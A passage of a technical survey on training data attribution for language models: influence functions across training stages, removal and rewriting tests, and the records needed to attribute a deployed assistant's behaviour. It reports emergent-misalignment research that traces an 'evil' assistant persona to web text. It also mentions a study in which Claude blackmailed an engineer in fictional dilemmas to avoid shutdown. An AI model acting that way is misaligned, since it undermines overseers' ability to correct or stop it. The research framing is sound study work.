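For documents A and B, this replaces the choice of $\alpha$ with the length of the fine-tuning run. If $\bar\eta K = 0.1$, the fraction of influence that survives in the first parameter is $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, so A's influence is 2.96, still above B's 2. If $\bar\eta K = 1$, the fraction is $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, and A's influence drops to 0.2. Setting $\alpha = 1/(\bar\eta K)$ in the penalty formula gives a similar fraction for the short run, 0.77, but a much larger one for the long run, 0.25. The penalty can therefore overstate how much of a document's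 influence survives fine-tuning.

SOURCE needs more information about training than an ordinary influence function does. It requires checkpoints from each segment, the learning rates and the number of steps, but not the exact point at which a document appeared. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in most experiments. Since the method needs gradients and an EK-FAC approximation at each checkpoint, the full version takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC. Another version reduces the computation by averaging the parameters within each segment, so it needs only one calculation per segment.

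The SOURCE experiments used models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, the largest being GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. They used the same kind of retraining test as the later ASTRA experiments. SOURCE generally outperformed influence functions, and its advantage was clearest for models whose training had stopped early.

Only two of the tests, both on image classification, involved sequential training on different datasets. In one, a network first learned to recognise handwritten digits rotated by four different angles, and then trained on digits at a fifth angle. The team scored the first-stage images for their influence on queries from the fifth angle. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did, but influence functions had to treat both stages as one combined dataset. Bao and colleagues could not compare their formula with SOURCE because its code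 was not available to them.

| Method | Fraction of a pretraining effect that survives fine-tuning, at curvature $c$ | Models tested across two stages | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues | 1 | Language models with 7 and 35 billion parameters | No retraining for the pretraining documents |
| Chen and colleagues, all weights updated | $\alpha/(c+\alpha)$ | A small image network | Removing single images, correlation 0.40 |
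| Bao and colleagues | $\alpha/(c+\alpha)$, with the leading $\alpha$ dropped | Language models with 560 million and 2.8 billion parameters | Finding sentences that state a fact |
| SOURCE | $e^{-\bar\eta K c}$ | Image classifiers | Retraining on random subsets |

Retraining experiments support some of these methods, but only for image networks. There is no such evidence for the rankings of pretraining documents that methods produce for large language models. SOURCE also assumes that the dataset is fixed at each training stage, so for an assistant trained with reinforcement learning, it misses how a pretraining document affects the rollouts.

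These fractions never exceed 1 when the curvature is nonnegative, as it always is with the Gauss-Newton matrix. So in the formulas, fine-tuning can preserve or shrink the parameter change that a document caused, but cannot enlarge it in any direction. A document's influence on an answer can still grow if fine-tuning removes an opposing part of its effect or changes the gradient of $f$. Because the formulas don't allow the parameter change itself to grow, they don't easily account for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning seems to amplify something that pretraining left in the model.

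### From web documents to a misaligned persona

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of web text that might have produced those representations. Their method uses activations rather than influence functions, so it needs neither a Hessian nor pretraining checkpoints.

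They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on good answers in the same fields. Fine-tuning on the harmful answers made 17 to 35% of the models' responses to unrelated questions misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that were more active in the misaligned models than in the comparison models. They picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to bypass safety rules.

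To find out which features could produce the behaviour, they added each feature's direction to a well-behaved model's activations. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment while keeping the answers coherent. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, represents an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant persona and made 62% of responses misaligned. Features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning changed most almost never had this effect.

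To link the features to documents, Vetter and colleagues then ranked one million web pages from Olmo 3's training corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly each page activated a feature on average. The top pages for several features described fictional villains, domination and coercive control. Other top pages, especially for features linked to sarcasm, covered very different topics in a similar mocking tone. Many were blogs, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters.

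None of the four models has a public pretraining corpus, so the ranking can show what kind of text activates a feature but not whether a particular page helped create it. The researchers describe the attribution as correlational, though they found that fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases.

### Why the web pages did not cause misalignment

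Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the pages themselves could induce misalignment. They chose three features, filtered the top 50,000 pages for each, and had a language model write a user prompt that each page could plausibly answer. They kept the 1,000 pairs that another model scored highest and made two datasets from them. For the reformatted dataset, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the page's content, tone and meaning. For the synthetic dataset, it used the page only as inspiration for a new instruction and response.

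The table shows results for the two Gemma models after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate. A response counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so the last column is the misaligned percentage divided by the share of coherent responses.

| Model and data | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned, as a share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reformatted pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 8.6% |
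| Gemma 2 9B, synthetic pairs | 6.3% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, reformatted pages | 4.6% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, synthetic pairs | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |

The researchers conclude that human-written pages do not induce coherent misalignment, while synthetic pairs derived from the same pages do. The pairs also induced misalignment across models. When Gemma 2 was trained at a lower learning rate on pairs derived from Gemma 3's feature, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned and 5% were incoherent.

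Much of the contrast arises because training on the reformatted web pages damaged the models' ability to answer questions coherently. Even after tidying, a web page is a strange reply to a user's request. At the lowest learning rate, neither dataset produced much misalignment. At an intermediate rate, the synthetic pairs made about 7% of each Gemma model's answers misaligned, with under 8% incoherent. Among coherent answers, the reformatted pages produced misalignment about as often as the synthetic pairs in Gemma 2, though very few coherent answers remained. In Gemma 3, they produced it clearly less often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these pages are poor fine-tuning data for an assistant, but weaker evidence that their content cannot misalign one.

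The content did matter in the synthetic version. Pairs based on random web pages gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected pages. For Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

The synthetic pairs differ from the other dataset both in giving direct replies to instructions and in being worded by a language model, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Vetter and colleagues suggest testing human-written instructions and replies about the same content. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the role of assistant, rather than teaching a new one. On this view, the synthetic pairs work because they show the assistant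 speaking as that character, whereas a page about a villain does not.

This would also explain how the pages could be important in pretraining and still fail as fine-tuning data. A base model may learn to represent villains from very many stories and blog posts, none of which contains an assistant. Training on 1,000 of them again once the model is an assistant does not recreate that process. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining or mid-training, which was beyond their computing budget.

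## Testing an attribution by changing the data and retraining

An attribution implies a prediction about how the model would behave if its training data were different, so the direct test is to change the data, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri's rankings of OLMo 2's preference pairs passed this test, as did Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence rankings of deliberately bad fine-tuning examples. The results were much worse when researchers ran the test in 2026 on an assistant's ordinary habits, such as using bold type or telling upset users that their feelings are valid.

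### The removal test and its controls

To test a ranking of fine-tuning examples, a developer removes the top $k$, trains again from the checkpoint where fine-tuning began, and measures the behaviour in the new model. The developer then does the same with $k$ random examples. If $B$ is the rate of the behaviour, the advantage of the ranking is

$$B_{\text{random removed}} - B_{\text{top removed}}.$$

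The random control matters because removing any examples leaves less data and usually fewer training steps, which can weaken a behaviour by itself. Comparing only with the original model would also count that effect as evidence for the ranking.

If the examples have labels, the developer can also remove exactly the ones known to be bad and retrain, to see how much filtering can help. If this does no better than removing examples at random, then a ranking that also fails to beat random removal did no worse than filtering by the labels.

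*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, adds a comparison with removing the lowest-ranked examples. It also distinguishes finding the kind of data responsible for a behaviour from finding the most consequential examples of that kind. Showing that a method does the second requires a random control drawn from the same kind of data. Paulo and colleagues had such a control because their datasets contained only bad advice.

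One run per condition is rarely enough, because two runs on identical data can give different models. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two conditions' averages, each over $n$ runs, has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 3$ percentage points, that is 4.2 points for one run per condition and 1.2 points for twelve. An advantage of 5 points would be ambiguous with one run per condition but fairly clear with twelve.

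Matching the runs also reduces noise. When *LoRIF* (2026) tests removing a single example, the runs with and without it use the same initial weights and data order. The batch that contained the example shrinks from eight examples to seven, and every later batch stays the same.

The developer also needs to check the model's general ability. A model whose fine-tuning went wrong may stop flattering users only because it no longer answers them properly. A benchmark such as GSM8K can detect this, and so can measuring behaviours that removing the data should not have changed.

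### The linear datamodelling score

Removing the top examples tests only one end of a ranking. The linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests the scores as a whole. In the version that Bae and colleagues used for SOURCE, researchers draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size, and train $R$ models with different random seeds on each. For each subset they average the measured quantity $f$ over the $R$ models, and compare it with the sum of the subset's influence scores:

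$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation over } j \text{ of } \sum_{z \in S_j} \mathcal{I}_f(z) \;\text{ and }\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(\theta_{j,r}).$$

They then average this correlation over many queries. Computing the score requires $MR$ training runs, and Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets. The correlations Wang and colleagues reported for ASTRA are scores of this type.

The LDS can reveal a method that gets the top of the list right and the rest wrong, but one of its weaknesses is noise. Suppose random variation between runs has the same variance as the real differences between subsets. With one run per subset, even perfect predictions would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the results. Averaging four runs per subset would raise it to 0.89. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise.

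Another weakness is that the LDS adds up individual scores, so it does not measure how well a method predicts joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a nonlinear model's direct predictions correlated at 0.738 with the retraining results, but its LDS was 0.386.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) followed small language models as they learned mathematics, and tested 48 removals in each of four windows of training. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the window where accuracy first appeared. The typical size of the measured effects fell by a factor of 44 from the first window to the last, so removing data from the last window could have hardly any effect even when the predicted ranking was almost perfect.

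### Filtering the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, ran the removal test on everyday assistant behaviour in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026). They had expected that removing the most important 5 or 10% of SFT examples would get rid of a behaviour.

The experiments used a small version of Olmo 3's SFT stage to make repeated training practical. Each run started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and trained a rank-64 LoRA on all of its attention and multilayer perceptron layers. The data were about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the reasoning model's SFT set. The sample kept the set's mix of categories but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

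They looked for behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models and chose seven:

- using bold type and other structured formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning politically liberal;
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party;
- telling users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

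For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked the training examples in four main ways. The first used ordinary influence scores, computed with EK-FAC. The second used a probe that scored each example's activations along a direction separating made-up responses with the behaviour from responses without it. The third measured how fine-tuning had shifted activations on the test questions and looked for training examples with a similar shift. In the fourth, a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated every example.

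The first experiment was a positive control, which tested the methods on data where the harmful examples were already known. The dataset mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned responses |
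|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Perfect filter | 6,000 | 0.00% |

In the table, removing the data EK-FAC selected lowered misalignment by 6.57 percentage points compared with the original model, but removing data at random lowered it by 4.78. With 800 responses behind each rate, the 1.79-point difference is about what chance alone would produce, even before counting variation between training runs.

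EK-FAC also removed more bad examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. It may have missed the most damaging examples. However, it did find the most damaging ones in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, so this result doesn't settle how well EK-FAC works in general.

For the seven ordinary behaviours, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples and, in a second round, the top 25%. No method, including those that had done well in the control, reliably beat random removal except on refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. For both-sides framing, they also had the judge filter the data in successive steps. The behaviour declined as the dataset shrank, but random removal reduced it just as fast.

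The one apparent success was probably a failure of the fine-tuning. Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks substantially reduced that behaviour, but the new model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours.

The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising case. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples, or about 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model use the phrase less, but each method's 2,500 may not have included all 50. The judge's instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging, which seems poorly suited to finding a specific phrase. Deleting every example that contains the phrase would be a simpler test.

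### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. SFT may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread over all the data, so no small group of examples matters much. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already contain the behaviours as part of one or more assistant personas, and SFT only elicits them by making the model act as an assistant. The second explanation resembles the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. Several further experiments help distinguish between the two.

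They trained new LoRAs on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the both-sides framing. Either explanation could account for this, since coding answers might carry weak signals of their own.

Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, " gives better evidence because it involves no training. With this opening, which many of its reasoning traces already have, the model behaved more like the fine-tuned one, and for some behaviours the gap closed completely. The researchers also took responses from the published SFT model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. The continuations suggested that the mid-trained model already had most of the behaviours.

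| Behaviour | After SFT on coding only | Mid-trained model, opening with "Okay, " | Removing top-ranked SFT examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No increase | No increase | Better than random |
| Validating feelings | Weaker than after full SFT | Part of the gap closes | No reliable advantage |
| Bold formatting | Weaker than after full SFT | Part of the gap closes | No reliable advantage |
| The other four | Present | Most or all of the gap closes | No reliable advantage |

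Elicitation is the better explanation for the last row. Bold type is harder to explain. Removing every bold marker from the training data and retraining did not reduce the share of answers with bold type, so the markers in the SFT data cannot have been its main source. But 25,000 examples without bold type might be expected to teach a model to stop using it. They did not, perhaps because this small training run was too weak to override the model's existing behavior.

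SFT seems to have taught the model to refuse. Refusal did not appear after training on coding data alone, and it returned when the researchers added the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal. Adding a random quarter instead would be a useful control, since it would also contain some refusals. Rosser and Lee think SFT also taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering did not remove that behaviour. So a behaviour that comes from SFT can survive filtering, either because its sources are spread out or because the rankings missed them.

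They also tried starting from the model before mid-training. It gave a usable answer as an assistant only 0.6% of the time, and opening with "Okay, " did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better from this starting point, especially for validating feelings with 10% of the data removed. Training on a single subject reproduced less of the full assistant than it had after mid-training. Both results fit the idea that mid-training had supplied part of the persona. Olmo 3's mid-training data include Tülu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that was also a source for the SFT data, so filtering the SFT examples leaves copies in the mid-training data.

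SFT data still matters under the elicitation explanation, because if any conversation can move the model into its assistant role, every conversation contributes a little. The first explanation predicts the same, so removing SFT examples can hardly distinguish the two. Removing assistant-style text from mid-training and then repeating SFT would distinguish them, but nobody has done this for these behaviours.

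The small scale limits how far the results extend to the real Olmo 3. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published SFT model. Full fine-tuning on all the data could teach behaviours that a LoRA trained on the 1% sample only elicits.

### Why a failed removal does not refute an influence score

Even perfect attribution scores can fail the removal test if the effect is spread across many examples. Suppose SFT raised a behaviour from 0 to 50% of answers, and all 25,000 examples contributed, with their contributions following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. The top tenth then contributes 35% more per example than a random tenth. If the rate is proportional to the total contribution, removing the top tenth lowers it to about 43%, compared with 45% for a random tenth.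 A test with 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so it would almost certainly fail to detect the difference.

In the opposite situation, where a behaviour has a few clear sources, retraining can also fail to reveal that an attribution is correct. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour start at −2, and 200 examples each add 0.04. The log-odds are then 6, a probability of 99.8%. Removing 50 of these examples lowers them to 4, or 98.2%. The 50 examples picked by the ranking were real causes, but the other 150 were enough to keep the behaviour likely.

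Redundant examples can also compensate for one another during training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01. If ten examples teach the same phrase, all ten gradients soon shrink. If a developer removes nine, $p$ rises more slowly, so the remaining example keeps a larger gradient for longer and does more of the teaching. An influence score from the final checkpoint misses this.

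A fairer test of the scores would compare the predicted and measured sizes of the change, over enough runs to detect it. A failed removal is strong evidence against a score only if the score predicted a clear advantage over random removal. Whatever the reason for the failure, it is evidence against using the ranking to clean the dataset. EK-FAC's result in the financial advice experiment is stronger evidence against the method than its results on ordinary behaviours, because the perfect filter in that experiment showed that a removable source existed.

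### Rewriting the same examples

Even when the attribution has identified the right examples, removing them can fail because they need to be changed in some other way. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by applying different changes to the same selected examples. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data. They studied abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

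The query was the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 such questions. Using EK-FAC, they took the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) with the most positive influence on abstention, which they called helpful, and the 1,600 with the most negative influence, which they called harmful. Then they retrained after making one of these changes:

- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight in the loss;
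- replacing each response with a short refusal to answer;
- replacing each response with a sentence that agrees to comply.

All runs for a model started from the same base model and kept the data in the same order.

Deleting and doubling examples are the changes that an influence score describes most directly, but their effects were unstable during training and were sometimes in the wrong direction. The effects did not vary consistently with the number of examples (800, 1,600 or 3,200) or with the weight.

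Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, after the researchers replaced responses with refusals.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
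| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Some of the gain came from models refusing too often. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% after rewriting helpful examples and to 68% after rewriting harmful ones. In a check on OLMo 2 1B, scores on general benchmarks changed only slightly more than they did after rewriting random examples.

Harmful examples could be the better targets because rewriting an example removes its old influence and adds that of the new response. If a helpful example has an influence of +2, a harmful one −2, and the new refusal +5, rewriting the helpful example adds 3 and rewriting the harmful one adds 7. Three of the four models fit this pattern, and Gemma 3 does not. By the same arithmetic, deleting the harmful example should add 2. Gains from deletion did not appear reliably, though a smaller effect is also easier to lose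 in noise.

Luo and colleagues say that rewriting does not test the influence estimate, because it introduces a response that the estimate did not cover. The rewriting results are evidence that EK-FAC found prompts where a different response would matter, but not that the original responses caused the model's behaviour. For instance, one of the supposedly harmful examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response answered confidently. Replacing that answer with a refusal teaches the model something directly relevant, whatever effect the original answer had.

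On OLMo 2 1B, rewriting the examples that EK-FAC selected had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those chosen by plain gradient similarity, high loss or a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe tended to select examples whose responses were already abstentions, so replacing them with refusals changed little.

The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B, this time with refusals of harmful requests. The model trained on the original data had a safety score of 84.1% on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to such requests.

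| Change to 1,600 examples | Random | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 80.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Double the weight | 85.3 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.8 |
| Rewrite to comply | 63.1 | 41.6 | 58.4 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples slightly lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones slightly raised it, the opposite of the prediction. Rewriting responses to comply lowered the score sharply even when the examples were chosen at random. On WildJailbreak, another benchmark of harmful requests, random selection lowered the score about as much as choosing the helpful examples did (from 79.2% to 34.6% and 33.4%, respectively). Much of the effect therefore comes from the new responses, though the ranking adds to it on some tests.

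Rewriting can also fail, as stripping bold markers from Olmo 3's data did. But that rewrite left the rest of each response intact, whereas Luo and colleagues replaced whole responses with a sentence that directly demonstrated the target behaviour.

### Rankings that follow the form of an answer

A ranking may also fail because it matched examples on something other than the behaviour. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They then compared the gradients for every pair of datasets, correcting for noise in the individual gradients. The cosine similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in two different kinds of format.

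The examples that LESS selected show the same tendency. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the full pool. This weakens the claim that LESS selects for the kind of reasoning a task needs. It also suggests a stricter control for the removal test, in which the random examples have the same mix of formats and lengths as the top-ranked ones. Without this control, removing the top-ranked examples may seem to remove the source of a behaviour when it only removes one type of answer.

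*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on practical tasks, because computing an LDS can take hundreds of training runs. Its task for detecting toxic data mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds safe responses that resemble the unsafe data, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. The first three methods used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

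| Method | Without the added safe responses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods mislabeled refusals of toxic requests as toxic responses, while the WildGuard classifier's scores barely changed. Like Li and colleagues' tests, these scores measure only whether a method recovers labels. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the model without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic, which improved the model's safety.

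LESS did no better than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data. A Llama 3 8B model trained on the data it selected scored 60.0% on MMLU and 59.5% on GSM8K, compared with averages of 60.2% and 59.6% over three random selections. A weighted version of RepSim reached 62.4% on MMLU but only 59.6% on GSM8K. LESS beat random selection in its original experiments, so its advantage seems to depend on the data pool and the model.

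Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that shared words no longer identified the source. With Llama 3.2, cosine similarity between gradients placed 58% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 55% for RepSim and 24% for BM25. No method was best on every task.

Removal tests also work better for facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents for a set of T-REx facts, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 30% with ordinary EK-FAC scores. It fell by 46% when they counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document and computed the gradients with the log-odds loss, which restores the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well.

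Repetition made the sources harder to find even for facts. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on invented functions, so its answers about a function could only come from the documents that described it. EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time when each function had one document, but when each had 50, only 45% of its top 50 were correct.

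## What it takes to attribute behaviour in a deployed system

The researchers discussed in the earlier sections had access to a model's weights and at least some of its training data. People who want to explain a commercial assistant's behaviour usually have access to neither. The output they see also comes from a larger system, of which the language model is one part.

### The records an attribution needs

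Each attribution method depends on records from training. A developer has to save most of these at the time, because they are hard or impossible to recreate afterwards.

| Record | Why an attribution needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact data for every stage, with chat formatting and the tokens that counted towards the loss | Nobody can score a missing example, and different formatting gives a different gradient |
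| The order of the data | Later examples may have more effect, and SOURCE needs to know at least which segment of training contained each one |
| A checkpoint at every stage boundary | Multi-stage influence uses the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and DPO's margin uses the SFT checkpoint as its reference |
| Learning rates, step counts and the optimiser's running averages | SOURCE uses the first two to estimate how much of an early effect survives, and LESS uses the averages to reproduce Adam's updates |
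| Every version of the reward model and of any automatic grader | A human comparison affects the assistant only through the rewards |
| Rollouts, with their rewards and probabilities | The finished model would write different ones |
| Code and computing power to repeat a stage | Without retraining, a ranking remains untested |

Some questions require only part of this list. To rank SFT examples by their influence on the SFT model, a developer needs that model and its SFT data. Explaining the behaviour of a finished assistant that has also been through reinforcement learning requires nearly everything on the list.

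Olmo 3 remains one of the most complete public records. Ettinger and colleagues released the source pools, the mixes they drew from those pools, and even the training logs. The difference between the pools and the mixes matters for attribution because a document in a pool may have appeared in training several times or not at all.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar release from a group led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters and accept images and audio as well as text. The group published a checkpoint for each main post-training stage, the SFT data, a pool of graded responses and the preference pairs built from that pool. Reinforcement learning comes before DPO in Apertus 1.5 but after it in Olmo 3, so analysis code written for one release could compare the wrong checkpoints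 in the other. DPO for the smaller model also used "online" pairs, which normally means pairs made from the model's own current responses, and these have to be logged, as rollouts do. The record also has to cover Apertus 1.0, because the new models inherit its 15 trillion tokens of pretraining.

A third release, described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), includes checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning, along with the data mixtures and training settings. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion of them for each token.

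Other projects publish material only from the later stages of training. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent whose developers released its training data and code but built it on a model whose pretraining data are not fully available. An outsider could trace its behaviour to the agent training but no further back.

Outsiders get only descriptions of the data used to train commercial assistants. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained on "large, diverse datasets" and then given "substantial post-training". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of sources for Claude 4: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, data from users who opted in, and data generated at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026)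 covers Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can't use these descriptions to calculate a gradient for even one training example, so only the company, or someone it gives access to, can attribute these models' behaviour to their data.

### The parts outside the weights

A user's question normally reaches the model with a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation. Changing this prompt can change the product's behaviour without any training. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with some safety issues by updating the prompt on claude.ai, and that it is working on them in training for future models. The same weights may therefore still show these issues in another product with a different prompt.

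OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a lighter example. Several of the company's models had a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. When staff noticed it in GPT-5.5, they added an instruction to suppress it to the prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool. Anyone who measured the habit in Codex after that would have underestimated how strongly the weights produce it.

An influence function can handle a system prompt $s$ if the query includes it:

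$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid s, x).$$

The scores then describe how training examples affect the answer under that prompt. They do not explain why the developer chose the prompt.

Other parts of the system may prevent the model's answer from reaching the user. An input classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier can stop or replace the answer. Some products pass certain requests to another model. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a broad range of biology questions put to Fable 5 go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Calculating influence on Fable's weights would not explain those answers, because Opus 4.8 generated them.

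Tools add text too. If an assistant repeats a false claim from a web page it has just opened, the claim need not have been in its training data, although training may still explain why the assistant relied on the page. Developers update all these parts often, so an attribution has to record the date and the version of each one.

### Did the model refuse, or did a filter?

A developer can locate the source of a refusal by switching parts of the system off:

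1. Save the whole input, including the system prompt, tool definitions and tool results, and note which model version answered.
2. Check the logs for a classifier that blocked the request or a transfer to another model.
3. Send the same input to the original model with classifiers and transfers disabled, and sample many answers.
4. Repeat this without the system prompt, and then without the tools.

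Suppose the product refuses 80 of 100 requests. With the filters off, the model refuses 15, and with the system prompt also removed, it refuses 5. Most of the 80 refusals come from the filters, and the language model may not have written any of their text. Only the 15 refusals that the model produces without the filters are suitable for an influence function on the model. The system prompt accounts for the difference between 5 and 15, though the model learned how to respond to such a prompt in training. If the filter is a trained classifier, the developer can attribute its decisions to the classifier's training data, using the classifier's score as $f$.

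Outsiders usually cannot switch the filters off, so they have to rely on weaker clues. Identical wording every time, an answer that breaks off partway, or a special stop code from the API suggests a filter. A refusal that discusses the details of the request and varies between samples suggests that the model itself refused. These clues can mislead, because developers can train a model to give a stock refusal, or have a model write the message after a filter has blocked the request.

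### Training examples that another model wrote

Even when every record is available, an earlier model may have written the highest-ranked example. Xiao and Aranguri could trace OLMo 2's preference pairs to the 20 models that wrote the responses, but explaining why one of those models wrote a harmful response requires examining that model's own training.

The instructions given to the writing model matter as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how often Claude misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning on model-written transcripts of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Transcripts written with extra instructions about values such as honesty and respect for rules lowered it to about 3%. The team deleted those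 instructions before training, so an influence function could pick out the transcripts that helped but not the instructions that had made them effective. A useful record of synthetic data therefore includes the writing model's version, its full prompt and any filter applied to its output.

In principle, one can chain the two models' influence scores together. Let $z$ be a document that the writing model $T$ trained on, and let the new model train on $N$ prompts $x$ with responses $y$ from $T$. To first order, the effect of $z$ on the new model is

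$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\big[\,\mathcal{I}_f(x,y)\;\mathcal{I}_{\log p_T(y\mid x)}(z)\,\big].$$

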